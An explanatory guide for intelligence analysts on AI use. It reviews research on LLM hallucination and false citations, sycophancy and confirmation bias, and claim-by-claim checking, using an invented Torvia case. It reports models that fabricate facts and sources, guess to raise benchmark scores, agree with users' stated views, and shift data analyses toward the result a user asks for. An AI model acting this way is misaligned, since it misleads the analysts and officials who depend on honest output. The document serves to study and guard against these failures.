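Generating hypotheses is among the safer jobs to share with AI, even though it looks like the most intellectual of them. If the model suggests that Torvia's president is moving two brigades to keep their commanders away from the capital, the analyst can test the idea against the leave report and drop it if it fails. The serious error is a missing explanation, and a neat list of six can seem complete when it isn't. Pfaff's objection applies here and is the reason for the order in the table. An analyst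 who writes their own list before seeing the model's has at least one version of the problem that didn't come from the model.

Key judgements stay with the analyst because no one can check them in time and the minister acts on them. But the forecasting contests are a good argument for also asking a well-tested system. If the analyst puts the chance of an attack at 25% and the system puts it at 45%, one of them may have missed something, and the analyst should find out what before signing. The system may simply not have seen the intercept. An agency could also collect both forecasts on a hundred of its own questions, seal them, and compare the Brier scores a year later. If the system scored clearly better on questions like Dresk, the agency would struggle to justify a rule that leaves the probability to the analyst alone.

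## Checking AI output for false statements and false sources

An analyst who uses AI to summarise reports or draft a background paragraph has to find any false statements in the result, including false claims about what a source contains.

### Why LLMs state falsehoods fluently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three gave wrong answers instead of saying they didn't know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

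The researchers trace such answers first to the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the training text never gives that birthday, the model can still write a sentence stating one, because it has seen thousands of sentences of that form. Errors therefore appear even if every sentence in the training data is true.

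The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half plausible errors, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The share of errors in what the model writes then has a lower limit:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements that land on the wrong side of the cut-off. The term $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid to false statements among all plausible ones, which is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, and is usually small after this stage. So a model whose probabilities can't separate true birthdays from false ones will also write false birthdays.

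For facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share missing from the data. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the data repeats them constantly. Intelligence reporting consists largely of one-off facts, such as a vehicle count on a particular day or one officer's fuel order.

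Later training reduces these errors, and it could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. But most popular tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess that has probability *p* of being right earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is better than the zero for abstaining only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

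When a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a model can improve its expected score by always guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an unanswered question scores zero, guessing helps only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. On a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers who choose models by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, the worse model because it gives many more false answers.

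Kalai and colleagues also told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. An analyst can still include an error penalty in the prompt, as long as they don't rely on it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which rewards plausible inventions. Researchers disagree about whether better training could end the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Both claims can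 be true, because a model that abstains avoids giving a false answer but still doesn't give the true one. Three of the four researchers behind the *Nature* article did the work at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as fixable. Their analysis also doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, and it removes most invented sources. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding, with two follow-up questions each. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Software then fetched the cited sources, and another LLM judged whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. On the research questions, web search had these effects:

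| Model | False references | Claims the source did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | fell from 38.6% to 7.0% | fell from 83.9% to 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | fell from 28.1% to 6.4% | fell from 73.8% to 51.6% |

Part of the remaining problem was that the models could not open PDFs from a link. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models cited papers they had not read in full. An agency can avoid this by giving its models complete reports. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when they have the document.

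Retrieval also can't supply a document that doesn't exist. No report describes the southern third of the rail yard at Dresk, so a model asked to describe it has the same incentive to guess as it would without retrieval.

### The errors an analyst meets

An invented fact usually appears as a precise detail that the analyst can't find in any original, such as the field hospital at Dresk, so precision isn't evidence of truth. British police once relied on a football match that an AI tool had made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Asking again in a fresh conversation can expose such errors, because invented details often change. In the later *Nature* article, withholding an answer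 whenever two attempts disagreed reduced the errors of all four models, though it also withheld some correct answers.

An invented source, such as a report number that is missing from the database or a link to a page that never existed, may look familiar. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes early tests in which invented references often combined real authors with fictitious titles. GPT-4o also invented more references on less familiar subjects, with rates of 28 to 29% for lesser-known psychiatric disorders and 6% for major depression. An analyst covering a small country should expect a rate closer to the higher figures.

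Sometimes the source is real but doesn't say what the draft claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported a vaccine's efficacy as about 91% and linked to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, so a reader who knew the subject would have had no reason to open the link. A subtler error is to cite the right document but get a detail wrong. Neither error is apparent until someone opens the source.

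A lost caveat is harder to see because nothing in the sentence is invented. For example, a draft states that Torvia has cancelled leave in two brigades, but doesn't mention that the report is second-hand. The analyst can find the error only by comparing the draft's wording with the report's.

An omission leaves no trace in the text. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a small test of coding assistants, deducted points separately for invented content and for omissions. Apart from the top performer, Grok 4, the models that invented least had lower overall scores, mostly because they left things out. A draft with no false statements may therefore omit the difficult parts.

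### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Tests of summarising are the simplest, because the article contains all the information the model needs. The software company Vectara runs the best-known one. Models summarise articles from a set of more than 7,700, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, and a specialised detection model looks for statements that the article doesn't support. The March 2026 rates below are second-hand, from Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026).

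*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three products on questions about supplied documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from those documents, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. The samples are so small that even if NotebookLM and ChatGPT were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap that large between them about one time in five.

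Three other teams examined citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from web sources, and tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Jeong gave models ten biomedical research tools and questions that science has not yet answered, then checked 4,863 citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested only the links, and counted a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy of the page.

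| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara, March 2026 | Summaries with unsupported content | 10.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 10.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| *Not Wrong, But Untrue* | Answers with any hallucination | 30% (12 of 40) |
| Fan and colleagues, with web search | Hallucinated claims, or whole answers for coding | 30.2% (Claude Opus 4.5), 38.2% (GPT-5.2, thinking mode) |
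| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims that the page does not support | 23% to 61% for the 11 closed models |
| Jeong | Working citations that do not support the claim | 15.9%, or 10.6% with a second judge |
| Rao and colleagues | Links to pages that probably never existed | 3% to 13% |

Much of the spread in these results comes from how the tests were designed. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and half of their research questions were about little-cited papers. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so some of the failures they counted may involve sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. Rao and colleagues call their figures conservative, but their method would count a real page as invented if the archive had missed it. An LLM judged the output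 in most of these tests, and Jeong has not yet compared the LLM's verdicts with those of medical experts. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, and the newest ones may do better.

The tests consistently show, though, that a working link is weak evidence that a claim is supported. In Jeong's test, 99.3% of citations led to a real record. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the closed models' links worked at least 94% of the time and led to a relevant page at least 80% of the time, even where most of the claims were unsupported.

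Onweller and colleagues also found that sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims when the model could make 2 searches or other tool calls, but 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. A longer search may find a report that a short one misses, but each sentence then needs more checking. Opus 4.6 also did worse in the main test than the older Opus 4.5, at 54% compared with 77%, so an agency has reason to measure again when it upgrades a model.

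Almost no studies have measured how often AI hallucinates in intelligence work itself. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty of the 74 studies in their survey of AI for open-source intelligence (OSINT) name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete OSINT system hallucinates. That system, which combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieval from a purpose-built collection, had a hallucination rate of 4% and failed to complete 11% of its tasks. The test data were private and curated, so others cannot repeat the test. Palmieri and colleagues treat 4% as a lower bound, obtained under favourable conditions.

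The figure of 74 somewhat overstates the evidence, because 14 of the studies concern unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing. The reviewers checked 48 studies for a measured error rate, and only one reported it. An agency therefore can't look up the error rate of a tool like the CIA's Osiris in the open literature and has to measure it on its own reports.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

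Suppose a model has written this about Torvia:

> Satellite images show about 200 armoured vehicles and a field hospital at Dresk. Torvia has cancelled leave in two brigades until the end of April, and a supply officer has ordered twelve days of fuel for them.

The analyst can check it in four steps.

1. **Split the draft into single claims.** A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. The two sentences above contain five.
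2. **Trace each claim to its original.** The original is the report, the image or the transcript, not another summary. A match shows only that the source contains the claim, and someone may have planted a falsehood there.
3. **Compare the wording and the caveats.** Numbers, dates, names and negations deserve a second look, as do words such as "about" and "reportedly".
4. **Look for what the draft leaves out.** This means going back from the reports to the draft.

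The first three steps give this result:

| Claim | Original | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 armoured vehicles are at Dresk | The images of 9 March show about 200, with cloud over the southern third | Right number, lost caveat |
| Dresk has a field hospital | No field hospital is visible | Invented fact |
| Torvia has cancelled leave in two brigades until the end of April | A source with a mixed record heard this from a relative | Lost caveat |
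| A supply officer has ordered twelve days of fuel | The call of 8 March contains the order | Supported, if the translation is right |
| The fuel is for those two brigades | The officer does not name the units | The source does not say it |

The last claim is the easiest to miss because each half checks out, but the model has joined two separate reports with the words "for them". The fourth step also finds that the draft omits the ministry's statement that the troops are on an exercise until 28 March. Without that statement, the paragraph reads as if the troops are preparing for an attack.

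Analysts can find omissions more easily if they write a checklist before opening the draft. Jeong graded answers using checklists, written in advance, of the facts an answer had to mention, the uncertainties it had to acknowledge, the claims it had to support with evidence and the mistakes it had to avoid. The correlation between two LLM graders' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when they used the checklists. Nobody has yet tested whether human graders agree with the LLM graders, but the method suits analysts. The checklist for Torvia would include the cloud over Dresk and the ministry's explanation, and would rule out presenting the cancelled leave as confirmed.

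After correcting the draft, the analyst should continue in a new conversation. Fan and colleagues found that 3 to 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers, because the model builds on everything already in the conversation.

### How many errors get through

A 4% error rate sounds low until the claims add up. Suppose that each claim in a paper has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that a two-page assessment contains 50 claims. The expected number of errors is 50 × 0.04 = 2. The chance of at least one is

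$$1-(1-0.04)^{50}\approx 0.87$$

If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong after the review, and the chance that at least one error survives is

$$1-(1-0.008)^{50}\approx 0.33$$

If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, one paper in three would still reach the minister with a false statement in it. To cut that to one in twenty, the reviewer would have to catch about 97%. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 80% would cut the share to about 8%, but only if the two tend to miss different errors. In practice they may miss the same ones, and people often check fluent machine text less strictly than they should.

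Real errors also tend to cluster. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Gemini's faulty answers contained an average of four hallucinations each. If errors came in groups of four, an average of two per paper would mean that only about 39% of papers had any errors, but each of those papers would have at least four. An analyst who finds one false statement in a draft should therefore recheck the claims they have already passed.

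An agency can also estimate a tool's reliability by checking a random sample of its claims. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing *n* claims without an error would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. The agency therefore has to check about 300 claims and find no errors before it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A single paper with 50 claims and no errors shows only that the rate is probably below 6%.

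### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Fan and colleagues give the clearest figure for checking time. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the cited research papers first. If each worked for ten hours, that is about five minutes per claim.

Suppose that writing the Torvian assessment by hand takes four hours, and that getting a draft from a model takes half an hour. The model saves 210 minutes, and with 50 claims to check, the analyst breaks even at 4.2 minutes per claim. At five minutes per claim, the paper takes 40 minutes longer than it would have without AI. At one minute, the analyst still saves 160 minutes. (These drafting times are invented, and a fair comparison would also allow for checking the handwritten version.)

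An analyst who has already read the five reports can probably check each claim in a minute. Checking takes longer for an analyst who needed the model to read 5,000 reports, because they have to find and open originals they have never seen. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* also concludes that checking may cancel out the time saved.

Even after checking, LLMs seem more likely to save time when sorting large numbers of short documents. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that LLMs can cut the time for sorting responses to government consultations from weeks to minutes, but it gives no error rates. One wrong label among thousands does little harm, so checking a sample of 300 may be enough. Checking a sample isn't enough for an assessment in which a single sentence can contain the key judgement, because an error there can do more harm.

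Software can do some of the checking. Maiya recommends comparing outputs with inputs automatically and having experts review the cited sources. A simple program could flag every number, name or date in a draft that doesn't appear in the cited report. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use on their own answers, and the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A smaller model used the same checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. On an agency's network, the equivalent is looking up each report number in the database.

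Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. The LLM judge that Fan and colleagues built agreed with their human annotators on 88% of claims, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge is accurate enough to help decide which claims to check first, but not to approve a draft, since it would differ from a person on about six of the 50 claims in the Torvian assessment. If there isn't time to check all 50 by hand, the analyst should start with the ones that support the key judgement, whatever the judge reports about them.

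## How analyst and model reinforce a first view

A draft with no false statements can still be slanted by what it leaves out. An analyst is less likely to notice the omission if the draft agrees with what they already believed, and it may agree because of how they phrased their request.

### Why a first explanation sticks

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects Heuer's articles for CIA analysts, written between 1978 and 1986, about what laboratory experiments meant for their work. He argues that people tend to perceive what they expect, and that this matters more than any tendency to see what they want. An analyst who has watched Winter Shield every March for ten years expects another exercise, whatever they hope for.

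Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as red spades. People identified the reversed cards more slowly and less accurately. They improved once they knew such cards existed, but never did as well as with normal cards, so knowing about the bias doesn't remove it.

Bruner and Mary Potter projected blurred photographs of everyday things such as a fire hydrant and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with a blurrier picture needed a sharper one to recognise the object, and so did people who had looked at the blur for longer. According to Heuer, they formed an early guess and fitted each slightly clearer picture to it. An analyst who has followed Dresk since the first cloudy image is in a similar position. A minister who first looks on 12 March, with all five reports available, may see the build-up more clearly.

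Reports also arrive one at a time, which makes each one easy to explain away. The fuel order could be for the exercise, the source who reported the cancelled leave has a mixed record, and nobody has dated the videos of bridging equipment. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but an analyst who needs all three should start to question the first view. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, an American review found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reporting with the previous day's instead of weighing all of it together.

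People also search for evidence in a one-sided way. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Most people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers increasing by two, and proposed sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets also followed the real rule, so Wason always said yes, which seemed to confirm the guess. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 51 people, nobody was right the first time.

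Testing examples that fit one's guess is often sensible, for instance when looking for something rare. But Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that it misleads when the guess is narrower than the truth, because the examples then fit both the guess and the truth. Heuer points out that many military warning signs likewise fit a planned attack and a bluff equally well. An analyst who looks for signs of a Torvian bluff will therefore find some even if Torvia is about to attack.

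It is harder to show that the bias has caused particular intelligence failures. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, suggested in a report that the bias had contributed to recent failures, but called the evidence anecdotal.

### How a model picks up the analyst's view

A model can respond to an opinion even when the user gives no reason for it. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only yes or no. Agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points when the user had already settled on an option, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

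Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?" to a statement than when the user asked a neutral question. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" but 48 points more when the user had settled on the option. An analyst who sees a new model disagree with "It's just an exercise, right?" could therefore wrongly conclude that their opinions don't affect it. Nearly every model agreed more with a tentative "maybe?" than with "right?".

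Half of these choices were matters of taste and half were weightier, such as job offers, and none had a correct answer. But Batista and Griffiths cite a study in which users said they believed a wrong answer, and models from seven families agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average. In controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026) found that statements drew more sycophancy than questions, and that the effect grew with the user's stated certainty.

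How often this happens in ordinary use depends on the subject, and nobody has published a figure for questions about foreign armies. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

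A stated goal can change a calculation as well as an opinion. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in the answer: the merger raised prices by 7 to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. Fourteen models then analysed the data by running code, with one of three instructions:

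- Determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger.
- Show that they do.
- Show that they do not.

Each model worked on each version 15 or 30 times. The researchers repeated all of this with the same data relabelled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 runs. They measured how far each model gave way by the share of its neutral estimate that disappeared when the user wanted to see no effect:

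$$\text{shift}=\frac{\text{neutral estimate}-\text{estimate under pressure}}{\text{neutral estimate}}$$

A model that estimates a 2% rise when asked neutrally and 0.5% when asked to show no rise has a shift of 0.75. The most accurate models under the neutral instruction often shifted the most, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson suggest that being able to see several ways to analyse the data and infer what a user wants may help a model when the instruction is neutral but mislead it when the user asks for a particular result.

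Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model asked to "show that" something is true could change the presentation and leave the estimate alone. That is the right standard for intelligence work, even if the wording can be read as an instruction to argue a case. The link between a model's accuracy and its tendency to give way to such prompts is less certain, because it rests on fourteen models, and a weak model's estimates may vary so much that they hide any shift. Still, an agency that compares models only on neutral questions won't find out how easily its analysts can push them.

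### Where the model's own habits add to the problem

A model may lean towards one explanation before the analyst types anything. Allen and Peterson note that models may inherit biases, including motivated reasoning, from the human writing they are trained on. If most published commentary treats Torvia's manoeuvres as bluff, a model will tend to do the same. The analyst has probably read much of that commentary too, so when analyst and model agree, their views may come from the same articles rather than from independent judgement.

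Models also test their guesses mainly with examples that fit them, much as Wason's less successful participants did. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested eleven models on a version of his number game, which each model played 80 times. In each of up to 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the real rule. Every model proposed more tests that agreed with its current guess than tests that contradicted it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting tests for each agreeing one. In Wason's experiment, the people who got the rule right first time averaged 1.79, and the rest averaged 0.24.

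The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. For the first, they told the model to take a property of its last example and try the opposite. For the second, they had it look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its reverse. Together the remedies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but that average matches only the six models that reason at length before answering. Among the five that answer directly, success rose from 19% to 25% with the first remedy and fell to 13% with the second.

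Three of the models ran both with and without longer reasoning. With it, they found more rules but proposed a smaller share of contradicting tests. All the models are now old, and a number game is very different from the Dresk case, but the first remedy is still easy to adapt. The analyst can ask what Torvia would need for an attack but not for a bluff, and whether any report mentions it, rather than asking for signs of pressure.

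### The loop, step by step

Suppose the analyst already leans towards the view that Torvia is applying pressure before the April talks.

1. The analyst asks which reports support that view.
2. The retrieval software looks for passages that resemble the question, so it finds those about the talks and may miss the cancelled leave. The model writes a helpful answer from what it receives.
3. The analyst checks the three supporting points, finds that all of them are true, and counts them as new evidence.
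4. The analyst is now more confident and asks a firmer question. The model responds to the firmer wording, and its earlier answer is still part of the conversation.

The mistake is in the third step. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave the exercise aside and suppose that the analyst gives pressure a 60% chance and an attack 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each supporting point seems twice as likely if the pressure explanation is true. Three such points raise the odds to

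$$1.5\times 2^3=12$$

or about 92%. But the analyst asked for supporting points, and the model could have found three whichever explanation was true. Finding them therefore says nothing about Torvia's plans, and the probability should still be 60%.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Imagine 100 analysts who reason perfectly, of whom 60 believe in pressure and 40 in an attack. Each gets evidence that a model has selected to fit their belief, and each takes it for a fair sample. Most of them become more certain, but on average the group's belief doesn't change:

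$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

Here *h* is an explanation, $d_0$ is the original evidence and $d_1$ is the evidence the model supplied. The analysts in this proof have no confirmation bias. They go wrong only because they don't know how the model chose $d_1$.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using the numbers 2, 4, 6 and the rule that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and stated their confidence, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. All the examples were supposed to fit the true rule, but the chatbot chose them differently for each group.

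| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm. Confirming examples left people much more confident than contradicting ones did, but the difference in how many found the rule could be due to chance. The gap between the random examples and the ordinary chatbot is too large to be due to chance, although more people dropped out of the random group than out of the others. This gap suggests that a simple precaution would be to read a handful of reports that neither the analyst nor the model has selected. The task took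 about five minutes and had nothing at stake.

Search engines can start the same loop. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Leung and Urminsky (2025) in which people often searched for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and didn't notice the slant or correct for it. A search engine can only return existing pages, but a chatbot writes a new answer to fit the question. In another study Batista and Griffiths cite, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated the agreeable answers as better, so an agency shouldn't choose a tool by asking analysts which one they like.

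### Research after seeing the answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether independent research can break this loop. In the study, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

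Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. After about 16 hours of research each, their final accuracy was 73 to 74%, no better than if they had copied every answer. Half of the freelancers had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer, but the list didn't help. Those who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

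Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the answers, and two others scored lower than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the wide spread fits the idea that GPT-4's answers pulled the 106 towards the same result.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. Automation bias may also have contributed. Some of the questions may also have been misleading, so someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same web pages.

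In a separate experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model that had got one of them wrong. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group moved less towards the model's answer and was more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the group's probability estimates were slightly worse, because the model was right on three questions out of four and trusting it usually helped. Reading both sides still makes sense for an analyst, because the model's mistakes about attacks matter most.

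### What carries over to intelligence analysts

None of these studies recruited intelligence analysts. The results about models probably apply best to intelligence work, since agencies use models from the same companies, although an agency's own instructions and documents may change how a model behaves. The results about people are less certain to apply. Analysts know their subject, have colleagues who will disagree with them, and can spend longer than 20 minutes on a question, but their evidence is less clear than that in a law question, and they often have to commit to a view early. Heuer's account has a similar weakness because it also relies largely on laboratory work. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls his book an attempt to interpret such findings for analysts.

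The proof by Batista and Griffiths is the strongest reason to expect the loop in an intelligence agency. It applies to anyone who mistakes selected evidence for a fair sample, however well trained they are, but it doesn't show how often analysts make that mistake. An agency could find out by giving two groups of analysts the same old case. One group would see the model's summary before forming a view and the other afterwards, and the agency would compare both groups' judgements with what happened.

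### One question, three wordings

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is an unreliable remedy. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), the instruction had little effect on a small model and made GPT-4.1 side against the user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also found that it could backfire. They nearly eliminated sycophancy in six models by having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Suppressing sycophancy may also make a model less responsive to good reasons to change its answer (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026), but these six models still responded to real evidence.

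An analyst can make a similar comparison by hand. Allen and Peterson recommend asking a question in a confirming, a disconfirming and a neutral form. For Torvia, the analyst puts each version in a new conversation with the same five reports and asks for the chance of an attack within 60 days. The answers below are invented.

| Wording | Chance of an attack | Reports the answer stresses | Reading of the fuel order |
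|---|---|---|---|
| "I think Torvia is only applying pressure before the talks. How does the reporting support this?" | 10% | Ministry statement, no visible field hospital | Too little for a campaign |
| "Is Torvia holding an exercise, applying pressure or preparing to attack? Give the evidence for and against each." | 25% | All five | Fits all three |
| "I think Torvia is preparing to attack. How does the reporting support this?" | 45% | Cancelled leave, bridging equipment | Enough for a first advance |

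The reports are the same each time, but the answers differ by 35 points. Some of that difference could be chance, so the analyst should run each version two or three times. If the neutral wording alone produces answers ranging from 10% to 45%, the analyst can't attribute the difference to slanted wording. If the gap between versions persists, the wording is affecting the model's answers, and the analyst shouldn't count any of the three as support for the key judgement.

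The content of the answers is more useful than the numbers. The first answer, the one this analyst would normally have asked for, omits the cancelled leave. The fuel order supports opposite conclusions in the two slanted answers, so it probably does little to distinguish pressure from attack. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts check whether each piece of evidence helps distinguish between the hypotheses.

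Comparing the two slanted versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the neutral one, because no wording is perfectly neutral. In Parikh's experiment, models answered yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question also named Willow, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?". For everyday questions, when there isn't time for three versions, the analyst can rephrase a statement as a question. Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

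If all three answers agree, the wording probably didn't determine them, but they could still all be wrong. The same report may be missing from each conversation, or the model may have learned the same view of Torvia from its training data. Asking a second company's model helps only a little if it was trained on the same articles.

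## Testing rival explanations with an AI assistant

Rewording a question shows whether the analyst's opinion has affected the model's answer, but not which explanation the evidence favours. For that, agencies teach structured analytic techniques, written procedures that make analysts set out and test their reasoning step by step. A 2004 American law made these techniques compulsory in intelligence production (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, 2018).

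Three of them deal directly with a fixed view. In devil's advocacy, one person makes the best case against the view most colleagues hold. In a red-team review, a separate group attacks the assessment or plays the adversary, for instance by planning the build-up at Dresk as Torvia's general staff would. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts score each piece of evidence against every rival explanation. ACH has the most detailed procedure, and researchers have tested it on working analysts.

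### ACH step by step

Heuer devised ACH at the CIA. The current version has eight steps, which the analyst could apply to Torvia on 12 March like this:

1. List every plausible explanation: an exercise, pressure before the April talks, or an attack. They shouldn't overlap, so the analyst has to decide where to put an exercise that Torvia has enlarged to frighten Selland.
2. List the relevant evidence, including things that are missing, such as a field hospital.
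3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the items that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The explanation with the total closest to zero ranks first.
6. Check how the ranking would change if an important item were wrong or meant something else.
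7. Report the conclusion, including how the other explanations compare.
8. Name future events that would strengthen or overturn it.

| Evidence | Exercise | Pressure | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 armoured vehicles at Dresk | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ministry says the troops are on an exercise | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fuel order for twelve days | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Leave cancelled until the end of April | −1 | +1 | +1 |
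| Bridging equipment moving towards the border | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| No field hospital visible | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **0** | **−1** |

Pressure ranks as the most likely explanation, as it did in the assessment the analyst sent to the minister. The first three rows fit every explanation equally well, so the analyst can delete them. The sixth step is more worrying because it shows that the ranking depends on the two weakest items of evidence. An exercise would tie with pressure if the second-hand report about leave is wrong, and an attack would lose its only negative rating if the cloud is hiding a field hospital.

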